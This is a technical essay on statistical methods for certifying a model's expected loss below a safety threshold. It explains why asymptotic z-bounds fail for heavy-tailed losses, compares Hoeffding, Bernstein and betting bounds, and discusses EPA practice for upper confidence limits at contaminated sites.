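The Central Limit Theorem guarantees that the coverage of the z-bound approaches 95% for every distribution with finite, nonzero variance. The 1956 theorem implies that its worst-case coverage is zero at every sample size. Both statements are true because the Central Limit Theorem applies to a fixed distribution as the sample size grows, while the worst case is taken over distributions at a fixed sample size.

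In the Central Limit Theorem, the distribution stays fixed while N grows. Here is what happens to the one-in-2,000 model, again with two-valued ordinary losses:

| Test answers (N) | Costly answers expected in the sample | Failure rate of the z-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 19% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 230,000 | 115 | 6% |

With 6,000 answers, only 5% of samples contain no high-loss answers. But a sample that contains only one, when three are expected, usually also gives a bound that is too low, which raises the failure rate to 19%. The rate approaches 5% as the number of answers grows.

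With N fixed at 230,000, consider a different distribution in which one answer in 460,000 has a loss of 46,000 nats. The expected loss is again 0.30, and 61% of samples miss every high-loss answer, so the failure rate is as high as it was originally. For any N, there is a distribution whose high-loss answers are rare and extreme enough to produce this failure rate.

Canay (2021), in *Intro to Uniformity*, distinguishes pointwise from uniform convergence by whether the sample size needed depends on the distribution. Under pointwise convergence, for each distribution P and any small tolerance, there is a sample size N(P) beyond which the failure rate is at most β plus the tolerance. Under uniform convergence, the same N works for every distribution in the class. The z-bound converges pointwise but not uniformly over the distributions with finite variance. A certifier who does not know P therefore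 does not know N(P), and cannot tell whether 1,000 answers, or a billion, are enough.

Econometricians usually present this as a result on the t-test. Passing a model because its z-bound is below δ amounts to a one-sided test that rejects the hypothesis "the expected loss is at least δ". The size of a test is the highest probability of rejecting the hypothesis over all distributions for which it is true. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, notes that for most nonparametric models the t-test has size one at every sample size, which means that in the worst case it is practically certain to reject a true hypothesis.

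*Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* proves this with a short construction, translated here into losses. A loss that is 0.30/p with probability p and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 0.30. With probability (1 − p)^N, all N losses in the sample are zero, and then the z-bound is zero too, as in the earlier example of harm rates. For any N and any probability c below 1, setting p = 1 − c^(1/N) makes this probability equal to c. For N = 1,000 and c = 0.99, p is about one in 100,000, and the model passes at least 99% of the time.

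An alert tester would be suspicious of 1,000 identical losses. Canay (2021), in *Uniformity of the t-Test*, therefore adds a little continuous noise to each observation. The values then all differ and the standard deviation is positive, but the t-test fails just as often.

Canay also shows that the t-test has size one even if all observations lie between −1 and 1. A ceiling on the loss makes strict bounds possible, but the z-bound is still not strict, so a certifier who clips the loss needs a different bound to get a strict guarantee.

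Skewness is unbounded in these constructions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Romano found that the t-test does not converge uniformly even for symmetric distributions on a fixed bounded interval.

Convergence is uniform again if the certifier can put a common limit on how extreme the losses are relative to their standard deviation. Canay requires that, for some power r greater than 2, the average of |loss − μ|^r divided by σ^r be at most a fixed number M for every distribution in the class. With r = 3, this average is the quantity ρ in the Berry–Esseen theorem. It is 2.7 for the two-valued losses and about 44 for the one-in-2,000 model. Romano proved uniform convergence under an even weaker condition.

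According to *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023), the t-test is not uniformly valid for distributions with "finite second moments", but it is for those with finite moments of a slightly higher order. The second result requires the common limit M as well as finite moments, because every distribution in the 1956 proof can have finite moments of all orders.

Uniform convergence is still weaker than a strict guarantee. It ensures that some sample size is large enough for the whole class, but it does not specify that size. At any smaller size, the failure rate may be well above β. Romano and Wolf reject it for this reason and require the stated coverage at every finite N.

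### Are such losses contrived?

The natural objection is that these distributions don't occur in practice. A loss of 46,000 nats on one answer in 460,000 looks contrived. *You can't estimate the mean* asks whether anyone has ever measured a quantity for which any result, however large, would be acceptable. *Testing Sign Agreement* calls the distinction between pointwise and uniform validity "largely technical" in many econometric applications, because under reasonable assumptions about the distributions, pointwise validity often implies uniform validity.

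The reply is right about the most extreme losses, which the proof needs because it rules out every possible formula at every sample size. But much milder losses are enough to make the z-bound fail on 1,000 answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a loss of 51 nats and the other losses are two-valued as before. The expected loss is 0.251 nats, just above the threshold. About 37% of samples contain no such answer, and the model passes about 30% of the time. Five tokens, each with a probability of about one in 27,000, together produce a loss of this size, and a single badly misjudged name or number might contain several improbable tokens.

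A ceiling on the loss would have to be quite low to exclude this kind of failure. A sample of 1,000 misses all the high-loss answers more than 5% of the time if they are rarer than about one in 334. At that rate, a loss of 17 nats on each is enough to raise the expected loss from 0.20 to above 0.25. An answer's loss reaches 17 nats if just two of its tokens have a probability of one in 5,000 each. Every actual model has a largest possible loss, since computers store only finite numbers, but this ceiling is of little use if it is in the hundreds.

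Assuming finite variance does not solve the problem either. *On the T-test* (2020) argues that textbooks in effect recommend the t-test for all distributions with finite variance, and shows that its results can be misleading even in large samples. *Testing Sign Agreement* also warns of substantial errors under distributions that occur in practice.

The reply is sound only if the certifier has knowledge from outside the sample that rules out the dangerous mixtures. *You can't estimate the mean* describes two kinds of assumption that would do this. The first rules out large values, as clipping does by construction. The second rules out rare values. For example, if every kind of high-loss answer occurs at least once in 200 questions, a sample of 1,000 misses any given kind less than 1% of the time. An engineer might be able to defend a limit on the loss from the way the model computes its probabilities.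 A minimum frequency for failures seems harder to defend, since safety testing is largely a search for rare failures.

A clean-looking sample does not provide this knowledge, since most samples in the one-in-2,000 example look clean. Romano extended the 1956 argument to show that many other assumptions are just as untestable. In Canay's account of this work, no test can establish that data are normal, because a normal distribution mixed with a tiny amount of another distribution is not normal but looks the same in almost every sample. For the same reason, no test can establish that the expected loss is finite.

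Outside knowledge is scarce for cross-entropy because its tail behaviour is not well understood. A certifier who asserts that very large losses are too rare to matter is therefore assuming much of what the certificate should prove. Hammouda and colleagues (2026) reduce the required knowledge to a lower bound on one number, the "effective sample size", but they prove that the data alone cannot supply this bound.

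## Strict bounds that need one more assumption, from 1963 on

The 1956 proof adds a loss that is too rare to appear in most samples but large enough to raise the mean above any given value. A strict upper bound is possible if the certifier can limit how much such rare losses add to the mean. A limit on the standard deviation, on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, or on the loss itself is enough, but it has to come from outside the sample.

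### How much loss can hide

A strict bound may fail with probability at most β. If an event's probability p is below 1 − β^(1/N), which is approximately ln(1/β)/N, a sample of N answers misses the event with probability greater than β. For 1,000 answers and β = 0.05, this threshold is the earlier limit of one answer in 334. The bound must therefore allow for the amount that such an event could add to the expected loss.

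How much rare answers can contribute to the expected loss depends on the assumption, and without one there is no limit. If no loss exceeds 10 nats, a fraction p = 1/334 of answers contributes at most 0.030 nats. If the standard deviation is at most 0.60 nats, these answers raise the mean by at most 0.60 × √(p/(1 − p)), or 0.033 nats. If the standard deviation is at most three times the mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their share of the expected loss to √(10p), or 17%.

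Suppose that losses cannot exceed 10 nats and that all 1,000 sampled losses are zero. A strict bound from any method must still be at least 0.030 for this sample. If it were lower, the method would fail too often for a model that has a loss of 10 on slightly fewer than one answer in 334 and zero loss on the rest.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a similar proof for a known standard deviation σ. It uses two distributions that are zero except with probability ln(2/β)/(2N), when one takes a large positive value and the other takes the negative of that value. At least a fraction 2β of samples of size N contain only zeros. On those samples, any estimator gives the same answer for both distributions, so it is far from at least one of the two means. Therefore, no estimator can guarantee an error below σ√(ln(1/β)/N) for every distribution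 with that standard deviation. In the developer's example, this bound is 0.033 nats.

### Limits on the spread

If the certifier knows σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives a strict bound:

upper bound = sample mean + σ/√(βN)

Under the inequality, any quantity with a finite variance is more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². The standard deviation of the sample mean is σ/√N, and setting 1/k² equal to β gives the formula. For β = 0.05, k is 4.47, compared with 1.645 in the z-bound. If the developer knew σ was 0.60, the margin would be 0.085 and the upper bound 0.285 nats, so the model would fail. A one-sided refinement lowers the bound only to 0.283.

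Chebyshev's bound becomes very wide for small failure probabilities. At β = 0.001, its multiplier k is 31.6, compared with 3.09 for the z-bound. Lugosi and Mendelson note that Chebyshev's bound is essentially the best guarantee for the sample mean when only the variance is known.

For losses that cannot be negative, an inequality that Pinelis and Utev published in 1989 uses the ratio c of the standard deviation to the mean. As Bates and colleagues present it, the probability that the sample mean is at most a fraction x of the expected loss is at most

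exp(−N × (1 + x ln x − x) / (c² + 1))

The certifier finds the x for which this equals β and divides the sample mean by it. With c = 3, N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, x is 0.765, and the upper bound is 0.20/0.765 = 0.261 nats. To pass at the threshold of 0.25, the developer would have to know that the ratio is at most 2.48.

The bound rises quickly with the ratio. The model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000 has a ratio of 15, so the same sample mean gives an upper bound of about 2.1 nats. Above a ratio of about 18, there is no finite bound. At that ratio, all of the expected loss can come from one answer in 334, and a sample may contain no such answer.

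Bates and colleagues suggest either estimating the ratio from the sample or varying it as a parameter. Estimating it loses the strict guarantee, because a sample that misses every 200-nat answer has a ratio near 3. Varying it is more informative, because the reader of a certificate can see how much spread the conclusion can tolerate.

### A ceiling on the loss

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 requires only that every loss lie between 0 and a known ceiling U. The upper bound is

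sample mean + U × √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any s > 0, the probability that the sample mean is at least t below the expected loss μ is at most e^(−sNt) times the Nth power of the expected value of e^(s(μ − loss)). Hoeffding showed that this expected value is at most e^(s²U²/8) whenever the loss lies between 0 and U. Choosing s = 4t/U² minimizes the resulting bound, giving exp(−2Nt²/U²). Setting this equal to β and solving for t gives the margin.

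With a ceiling of 10 nats, the developer's margin is 0.387 and the upper bound is 0.587, more than twice the threshold. The margin is so large because the formula allows for the worst case, in which half the losses are 0 and half are 10, with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The actual losses vary much less.

Hoeffding's paper also contains a tighter inequality, which takes into account that losses with a low mean cannot vary that much. If the mean is μ, the variance is at most μ(U − μ). Writing t for the sample mean and R for a candidate expected loss, both divided by U, the upper bound is the largest R for which

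t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)) ≤ ln(1/β)/N

This gives 0.328 nats. A later inequality by Bentkus, which compares the sample mean with a binomial count, gives about 0.31.

Using the actual variance should help further. If the certifier knew both σ and U, Bennett's inequality would give a margin of σ√(2 ln(1/β)/N) + U ln(1/β)/(3N), and the upper bound would be 0.256. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the unknown σ with the sample standard deviation S:

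upper bound = sample mean + S × √(2 ln(2/β)/N) + 7U ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Their proof first bounds the true standard deviation. For losses between 0 and U, it exceeds S + U√(2 ln(2/β)/(N − 1)) with probability at most β/2. They then apply Bennett's inequality, using this bound as the standard deviation and the remaining β/2 as the failure probability. In the developer's sample, S is 0.60, but the first step allows a true standard deviation of up to 1.46 nats, because a few losses near 10 could be missing from the sample. The resulting upper bound on the mean loss is 0.338 nats, which is 0.138 (0.052 + 0.086) above the sample mean.

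With 1,000 answers, this empirical Bernstein bound is slightly worse than the tighter Hoeffding bound. But its last term shrinks as 1/N, and with 10,000 answers its margin is 0.025 nats, compared with 0.036 for the tighter Hoeffding bound.

### Betting against a candidate mean

A more recent method comes much closer to the tightest possible bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each candidate value of the expected loss by betting against it. If the bettor makes a lot of money, the candidate is probably wrong. Bates and colleagues adapted the method to give an upper bound as follows.

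1. Divide all losses by U, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and pick a candidate R for the expected loss on the same scale.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. Before looking at each loss, choose a stake between 0 and 1, using only the losses already seen.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 − stake × (loss − R). The wealth grows if the loss is below R and shrinks if it is above.
4. Reject R if the wealth ever exceeds 1/β, which is 20 for β = 0.05.
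5. Report the smallest rejected R, multiplied by U, as the upper bound.

The guarantee holds because the game is fair when R is the true expected loss. Each factor then averages 1, whatever the stake, so the bettor's wealth is never negative and stays at 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such wealth ever reaches 1/β is at most β, so the true expected loss is rejected in at most 5% of samples. Since wealth increases with R, rejecting one candidate also rejects every higher one. The upper bound therefore falls below the true value only if the true value is rejected.

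The developer's 1,000 answers have 900 losses of zero and 100 losses of 2 nats. With a ceiling of 10 and a constant stake of 1, R is 0.025 for a candidate of 0.25 nats. Each zero loss multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and each loss of 2 nats multiplies it by 0.825, so the final wealth is 1.025^900 × 0.825^100, or 19.8, just short of 20. The final wealth is only 0.13 for 0.20 nats and about 2,900 for 0.30. Based on final wealth alone, the upper bound is 0.250 nats, almost exactly the threshold. In most orderings of these losses, the wealth for 0.25 exceeds 20 at some earlier point, and the model narrowly passes. The result can therefore depend on the order of the questions, which the certifier must fix before seeing any losses.

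The choice of stake affects only how tight the bound is. Bates and colleagues set the stake to √(2 ln(1/β)/(N × variance)), capped at 1, and estimate the variance from the losses seen so far. Their estimate starts at 1/4, the highest variance possible on this scale, so the early stakes are small.

Betting's advantage is clearest when all 1,000 losses are zero. With a ceiling of 10, Hoeffding's simple bound is 0.387 nats and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.086. Betting with a stake of 1 gives 0.030, which matches to three decimal places the minimum for any strict bound. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting, with particular choices of stake.

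### The price in test cases

The table compares the bounds for the developer's losses. The last column gives the number of answers needed for a margin of 0.05 nats, where the margin is the distance between the sample mean and the threshold.

| Bound | What the certifier must know | Upper bound for N = 1,000 | Answers for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-bound (asymptotic) | Finite variance | 0.231 | 390 |
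| Chebyshev | Standard deviation at most 0.60 | 0.285 | 2,880 |
| Pinelis–Utev | Standard deviation at most 3 times the mean | 0.261 | 1,400 |
| Hoeffding, simple | No loss above 10 | 0.587 | 60,000 |
| Hoeffding, tighter | No loss above 10 | 0.328 | 5,400 |
| Empirical Bernstein | No loss above 10 | 0.338 | 3,700 |
| Betting, stake of 1 | No loss above 10 | 0.250 | 1,000 |

A strict bound based on betting needs about 2.6 times as many answers as the z-bound, and the ratio falls as the sample grows. Hoeffding's simple bound needs 150 times as many, so a developer who compares the z-bound only with Hoeffding's would overestimate how many answers a strict bound requires. Romano and Wolf had already shown in 2000 that, for losses with a known range, a strict interval can be as efficient as an asymptotic one in large samples, and they called the drop in efficiency "negligible".

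Asymptotic intervals can still tempt researchers when samples are small or hard to obtain. In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) estimated error certificates for small neural networks with randomly drawn weights, and compared three ways of allowing for the randomness. For a network that tells odd from even handwritten digits, an asymptotic interval gave a certified error rate of 7.0%, compared with 10.8% and 11.8% for the other two methods. Ujváry and colleagues describe the interval's assumptions as reasonable but hard to check.

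### Why robust estimators do not solve the problem

Another approach replaces the sample mean with an estimator that a few extreme values cannot distort. The median-of-means estimator divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. Assuming only a finite variance σ², Lugosi and Mendelson prove that with about 8 ln(1/β) blocks, the estimator's error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/β)/N) with probability at least 1 − β.

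*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) obtained much better constants. Its estimator is the θ that makes the sum of ψ(α(loss − θ)) over the sample zero, where α is a scale factor. If ψ(x) were x, θ would be the sample mean. Catoni instead uses a ψ that is close to x near zero but grows only logarithmically for large x, such as ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x. The estimate falls short of the expected loss by more than σ√(2 ln(1/β)/(N − 2 ln(1/β))) with probability at most β.

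These estimators are most useful at small failure probabilities. For N = 1,000, σ = 0.60 and β = 0.001, Chebyshev's margin for the sample mean is 0.60 nats. The guaranteed error is about 0.28 for the median of means and 0.071 for Catoni's estimator, close to the z-bound's 0.059.

But all of these error bounds contain σ. If the developer knew that σ was at most 0.60, Catoni's method would certify the model at β = 0.05, with an upper bound of about 0.245 nats. If σ is unknown, the error is still small relative to σ, but the certifier can't calculate how large it is. Catoni writes that in this case it is "impossible to provide any *observable* confidence intervals". His method can still estimate the mean well by computing an interval for each of many assumed variances and taking the middle of the smallest one that overlaps all the larger ones.

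Catoni also shows that a limit on the kurtosis can replace a limit on the variance, because it lets us estimate the variance. This is again an assumption about rare losses. If one answer in 334 had a loss large enough to account for nearly all the variance, the kurtosis would be over 300, so a low limit on the kurtosis rules out such a distribution.

A robust estimator with a guessed σ can be worse than the z-bound. Suppose the developer wrongly assumes σ = 0.60 for the model that has an expected loss of 0.30 and a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000. If the sample contains one such answer, the z-bound rises to 0.73, which is above the expected loss. Catoni's estimator discounts the extreme value, so its bound is typically about 0.29, which is too low. Robust estimators reduce the influence of a few very large observations, but in a safety test those observations may be the only sign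 that the model is dangerous.

### Putting a ceiling on cross-entropy

A ceiling on the loss is the only one of the three assumptions that a developer can impose. Clipping the losses at U does this, and it requires no access to the model beyond the losses. The developer must choose U before seeing the test losses, because the bounds above assume a ceiling that doesn't depend on the sample.

A floor on the predicted probabilities has nearly the same effect as clipping the loss. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes a version that keeps every predicted probability at or above a positive constant. For a single prediction, a floor of 10⁻⁴ limits the loss to 9.21 nats, which is the same as clipping it at that value. For a 20-token answer with this floor on each token, the limit is 184 nats, which is too high to be useful.

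A third method mixes the model's prediction with a uniform one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* replaces the probability p of each token with

(1 − α)p + α/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a small weight. No token then has a probability below α/V, so its loss is at most ln(V/α). For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.01, this is 15.4 nats. A larger α lowers the ceiling but raises the average loss, because it takes probability away from good predictions.

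Unlike clipping, mixing produces a new model whose true cross-entropy is bounded above. If the developer deploys this model, the certificate applies to its unaltered loss. With α = 0.01, however, about 18% of generated 20-token answers would contain at least one token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Mixing can also add as much as 0.01 nats to the loss of each token, or 0.20 nats over 20 tokens, which equals the developer's entire average loss. If the developer deploys the original model instead, the certificate is about a different model from the one in use.

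The last method limits the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. If every logit lies between −B and B, the probability of any token is at least e^(−2B)/V, so its loss is at most 2B + ln V. For B = 10 and the same vocabulary, this bound is 30.8 nats per token.

Sometimes a developer can derive such a limit from the model instead of imposing it. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, certify how far an update changes a classifier's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average difference of log probabilities). Their certificate applies to classifiers with a single linear layer whose input features have known ranges. They use these ranges to derive a range for the divergence, then apply the empirical Bernstein bound. Without a certificate, choosing the update size at which the *sampled* divergence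 reached its limit succeeded in only about half of their trials.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, take a similar approach to training. They use formal verification to compute a region that the model's parameters cannot leave when training examples change. If this region is bounded, they can also certify a range for the loss. Their largest experiments train a classification layer on top of a large language model. The guarantee limits the gap between training loss and future loss averaged over all training sets, so it does not certify any particular model.

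### Bounds for whole language models

Researchers have used these ceilings to bound the future loss of language models from their training data, without a separate test sample. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* starts from the inequality

expected loss ≤ average loss + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/β))/(2m))

where Δ is the range of the loss, m is the number of documents and P(h) is a weight that the researchers assign to each possible model h before seeing the data. Without the term ln(1/P(h)), this is Hoeffding's simple bound. The extra term is needed because training picks the model that fits these particular documents. The weight is larger for models with a short description, so a compressed model gets a tighter bound.

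For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the best bound was 12.12 bits per token (8.4 nats), compared with a loss of 15.62 bits for uniform guessing. This required training a heavily compressed version whose loss on new text was 10.53 bits. The ordinary model had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far above the loss from uniform guessing.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the paper uses Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. The model also sets a separate α for each token, which lowers the ceiling on the loss where confidence is least justified. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B and 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, compared with 14.97 for random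 guessing. These models needed no special training, but their weights had to be rounded to a few bits each.

The 2024 bound covers less than a safety certificate would need. It limits the average loss when new next tokens are drawn for contexts already in the dataset. As Lotfi and colleagues state, it does not cover new contexts, and most of the contexts a deployed model receives are new.

Later work has extended these bounds but still needs the loss to have a limited range. Bazinet and colleagues bound the loss of a simple surrogate model and add a measure of how much the original model disagrees with it. The original model can stay unchanged, but the range of the loss still multiplies each surrogate bound they use. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) gives a bound on next-token cross-entropy that contains a similar factor, which increases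 with the number of earlier tokens each prediction depends on.

Certifying a model is easier for a developer with 1,000 held-out answers, because the model is fixed before the test and the bound needs no term for its complexity. Betting methods also give a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. The only remaining difficulty is the need for a ceiling on the loss.

### What clipping leaves out

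Any loss is the sum of its clipped value and the excess above the ceiling. The expected loss therefore splits in the same way:

expected loss = expected clipped loss + expected excess above U

A strict bound for the clipped loss covers only the first part. The 1956 theorem rules out a useful strict bound for the second.

The model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000 has an expected loss of 0.30 nats, above the threshold of 0.25. Clipping at 10 nats reduces the contribution of those answers from 0.10 to 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 nats, which lowers the expected loss to 0.205. With enough test answers, a strict method will almost always certify that the expected clipped loss is below 0.25. That certificate will be correct, but it does not bound the true expected loss of 0.30. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the clipped loss more precise.

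Raising the ceiling U leaves out less of the loss but widens the bound. With U = 200, clipping would change none of this model's losses. But losses of 200 on one answer in 334 could be missing from the sample and still add 0.60 nats to the true mean, more than twice the threshold. On 1,000 answers with the developer's mean and standard deviation, the empirical Bernstein bound would be nearly 2 nats. The developer would need 20,000 answers to bring the amount the sample could miss back down to 0.030 nats.

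Whether the part of the loss that clipping removes matters depends on the purpose of the certificate. A loss of 10 nats means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.000045. If a probability this low counts as a complete failure, the difference between 10 and 200 nats may be irrelevant, and the clipped loss is a reasonable measure of safety. The developer should then choose the threshold with the clipped loss in mind from the start, because a threshold chosen for the original cross-entropy has a different meaning once the losses are clipped.

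### Quantiles and the probability of a large loss

Some properties of the losses can be certified without assuming a ceiling on the losses or a limit on their variance. One is the probability that a loss exceeds a chosen value. The certifier scores each answer 1 if its loss is above that value and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores to estimate the probability. The scores never exceed 1, however large the losses are.

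For scores of 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If k of N losses exceed the chosen value, the upper bound is the largest p for which a binomial count with N trials and success probability p has at least a β chance of being k or lower. For k = 0, this is 1 − β^(1/N), the formula used earlier for harm rates. If none of the developer's 1,000 losses exceeds 10 nats, the developer can certify that at most 0.30% of future answers have a loss above 10 nats. If three do, the bound is 0.77%.

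The same reasoning gives upper bounds for quantiles. The 99% quantile is the value that 99% of losses do not exceed. In a sample of 1,000, about ten losses should be at or above it, and only about 3% of samples have fewer than five. The fifth-largest loss is therefore a strict upper bound for the 99% quantile at β = 0.05. The largest loss is a strict upper bound for the 99.7% quantile. For higher quantiles, a sample of 1,000 gives no bound at this β, because the chance that it contains no loss that high is more than 5%. Certifying the 99.9% quantile takes at least 2,995 answers.

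Statisticians have made such statements since the 1940s using tolerance regions, which contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. These regions require only i.i.d. data.

A developer can combine such a statement with a bound on the clipped loss by allowing each a failure probability of 0.025. If none of the 1,000 losses exceeds 10 nats, the developer could then certify a bound on the expected clipped loss and that at most 0.37% of answers have a loss above 10 nats. The second claim is true for the model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000, since the actual share is 0.05%. To bound the full expected loss, the developer would also need to know how large the losses in that 0.05% can be.

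## Upper limits for contaminated sites, from 1992 on

Environmental regulators have certified means of this kind for decades. Contaminant concentrations in soil cannot be negative, most are low, a few are very high, and nobody knows beforehand how high the highest is. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to decide from a small number of samples whether a site is safe.

EPA uses the mean because its toxicity limits refer to average exposure over a lifetime, and a person who moves about a site at random is exposed to the average concentration. Its 1989 manual for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, called for a "95 percent upper confidence limit" on this mean, an upper bound with β = 0.05. Risk assessors kept asking how to calculate it, so the agency set up a team in 1991 to answer them. EPA's *Transmittal of Interim Bulletin Volume 1, Number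 1*, a memorandum of June 1992, sent the team's answer to the regional offices.

Regulators presume that a site is contaminated and declare it clean only if the upper limit is below the cleanup standard. The logic is the same for a safety certificate, with the threshold δ in place of the cleanup standard.

### The 1992 formulas

EPA gave two formulas. For normally distributed concentrations, it prescribed the t-bound. For lognormal ones, whose logarithms are normally distributed, it prescribed a formula that C. E. Land had published in 1971:

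limit = exp(m + s²/2 + sH/√(N − 1))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the log concentrations, and H is a number from Land's tables that depends on s and N. The limit has exact coverage if the concentrations are lognormal. EPA made it the usual choice for soil because, in its experience, most large soil data sets looked lognormal.

EPA illustrated both formulas with 15 chromium measurements, 14 of them between 10 and 230 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) and one of 1,300. The normal formula gave a limit of 325 mg/kg and the lognormal formula gave 502. The single high measurement accounts for 49% of the total. If the crew had missed that spot, the normal formula would have given a limit of 129 mg/kg from the other 14 samples, below the 175 mg/kg mean of all 15. The lognormal formula would still have given about 240, because it extrapolates from the spread of the ordinary values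 to high values that are missing from the sample.

The bulletin warned that if the crew has not adequately sampled the heavily contaminated parts of a site, the normal formula can give a limit below the true mean, even when the data look normal. Its advice on sample size was less careful. It said that 20 to 30 samples give fairly consistent results because the limit then lies close to the sample mean, but this doesn't show that the limit is likely to be above the true mean. Without the 1,300 measurement, the t-bound for chromium is only 34 mg/kg above the sample mean, but it is a worse upper limit for the true mean.

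When the upper limit on the mean exceeded the highest measurement and more sampling was impractical, assessors could use the highest measurement instead. EPA added that the true mean might be even higher than that measurement.

### Trouble with the lognormal limit

Singh, Singh and Engelhardt (1997), in *The Lognormal Distribution in Environmental Applications*, an issue paper for the agency, argued that Land's limit was often absurdly high. In one example, they imitated a partly clean site by drawing ten values from a normal distribution with mean 100 and five from another with mean 1,000, so the true mean was 400. The 15 values passed a test for lognormality. Land's formula gave a limit of 4,151, more than three times the highest value in the sample, while the z-bound was 596.

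The lognormal limit can also rise when a clean sample should lower it. In a later example from the same group, 15 samples gave a lognormal limit of 37,726. Adding one sample with no detectable contamination raised it to 40,313, although every other limit fell. A very low value increases the spread of the logarithms, and in the lognormal formula a larger spread implies a longer upper tail.

An inflated limit usually makes assessors too cautious, which can lead to an unnecessary cleanup. But Singh and colleagues point out that when assessors use an inflated limit to estimate the natural background level, a contaminated area can pass as background. Similarly, a developer who compared a new model with an inflated bound on an old model's loss could fail to notice that the new model is worse.

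### The alternatives

EPA's *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) updated the bulletin with alternative methods, and a 2014 directive on groundwater, EPA (2014), still builds on both documents. Two months before the 2002 guidance, Singh, Singh and Iaci (2002), in *Estimation of the Exposure Point Concentration Term Using a Gamma Distribution*, had compared the main candidates:

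- **Student's t** uses the t-bound and makes no allowance for skewness.
- **The skewness-adjusted limit**, from a 1995 paper by L. Chen, adds the Edgeworth correction, g(1 + 2z²)/(6√N), to the z-bound's multiplier, where g is the sample skewness.
- **The Chebyshev limit** is the sample mean plus 4.36 × S/√N. It is not strict, because S replaces the true σ.
- **The bootstrap-t limit** computes Student's statistic for many samples redrawn from the original one, and uses the 5th percentile of these values in place of the one from Student's table.
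- **The gamma limit** assumes a gamma distribution, a right-skewed family that includes the exponential. If the shape parameter k is known, the sample mean divided by the true mean follows a rescaled chi-squared distribution, which gives an exact limit. In practice k is an estimate, so an "adjusted" version uses a stricter percentile for small samples.

The skewness-adjusted limit corrects too little when the true skewness is much larger than √N. The sample skewness can never exceed √N, a value it reaches when all observations but one are equal. The correction therefore adds at most (1 + 2z²)/6, or 1.07, to the multiplier, which cannot rise above 2.71 at any sample size.

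### Coverage in the 2002 simulations

Singh and colleagues measured coverage on gamma distributions with ten values of the shape parameter k, from 0.1 to 10. The skewness is 2/√k, so it ranged from 6.3 down to 0.63. For each k and each of eight sample sizes between 5 and 100, they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often each 95% limit was above the true mean.

| Limit | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Student's t | Below 95% throughout |
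| Skewness-adjusted | Below 95%; close to it only for skewness up to 0.82 and more than 50 samples |
| Bootstrap-t | About 90%, approaching 95% as the sample grows |
| Chebyshev | At least 95% for skewness below 2.8; too low above that, mainly with fewer than 20 samples |
| Adjusted gamma | About 95% or more for skewness up to 4.5, at every sample size |
| Lognormal (Land) | Almost 100% |

These results contradict the common advice that 30 samples are enough for the Central Limit Theorem. According to the paper, the t-bound is acceptable only if the data are normal, or if they are mildly skewed and the sample is large. The leading Edgeworth term also implies that keeping the z-bound's failure rate below 6% requires about 81 samples at a skewness of 0.82 and about 4,800 at 6.3, far more than the simulations used.

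For skewed data, the paper recommends the gamma limit if a test does not reject the gamma distribution, and the Chebyshev or bootstrap-t limit otherwise. However, every simulated sample came from a gamma distribution, which favored the gamma limit. Two of the paper's worked examples show how much this matters. One is a gamma sample of 15 that also passed a test for lognormality, and the other is a lognormal sample of 20 that also passed a test for the gamma distribution. The skewness-adjusted figure for the lognormal sample is calculated here from the published data.

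| | Gamma sample | Lognormal sample |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 20 | 13,360 |
| Sample mean | 18.2 | 1,284 |
| Student's t | 38.8 | 2,518 |
| Skewness-adjusted | 47.5 | 3,090 |
| Chebyshev | 69.2 | 4,395 |
| Adjusted gamma | 98.1 | 3,278 |
| Bootstrap-t | 102.4 | 5,823 |
| Lognormal (Land) | 54 trillion | 87,052 |

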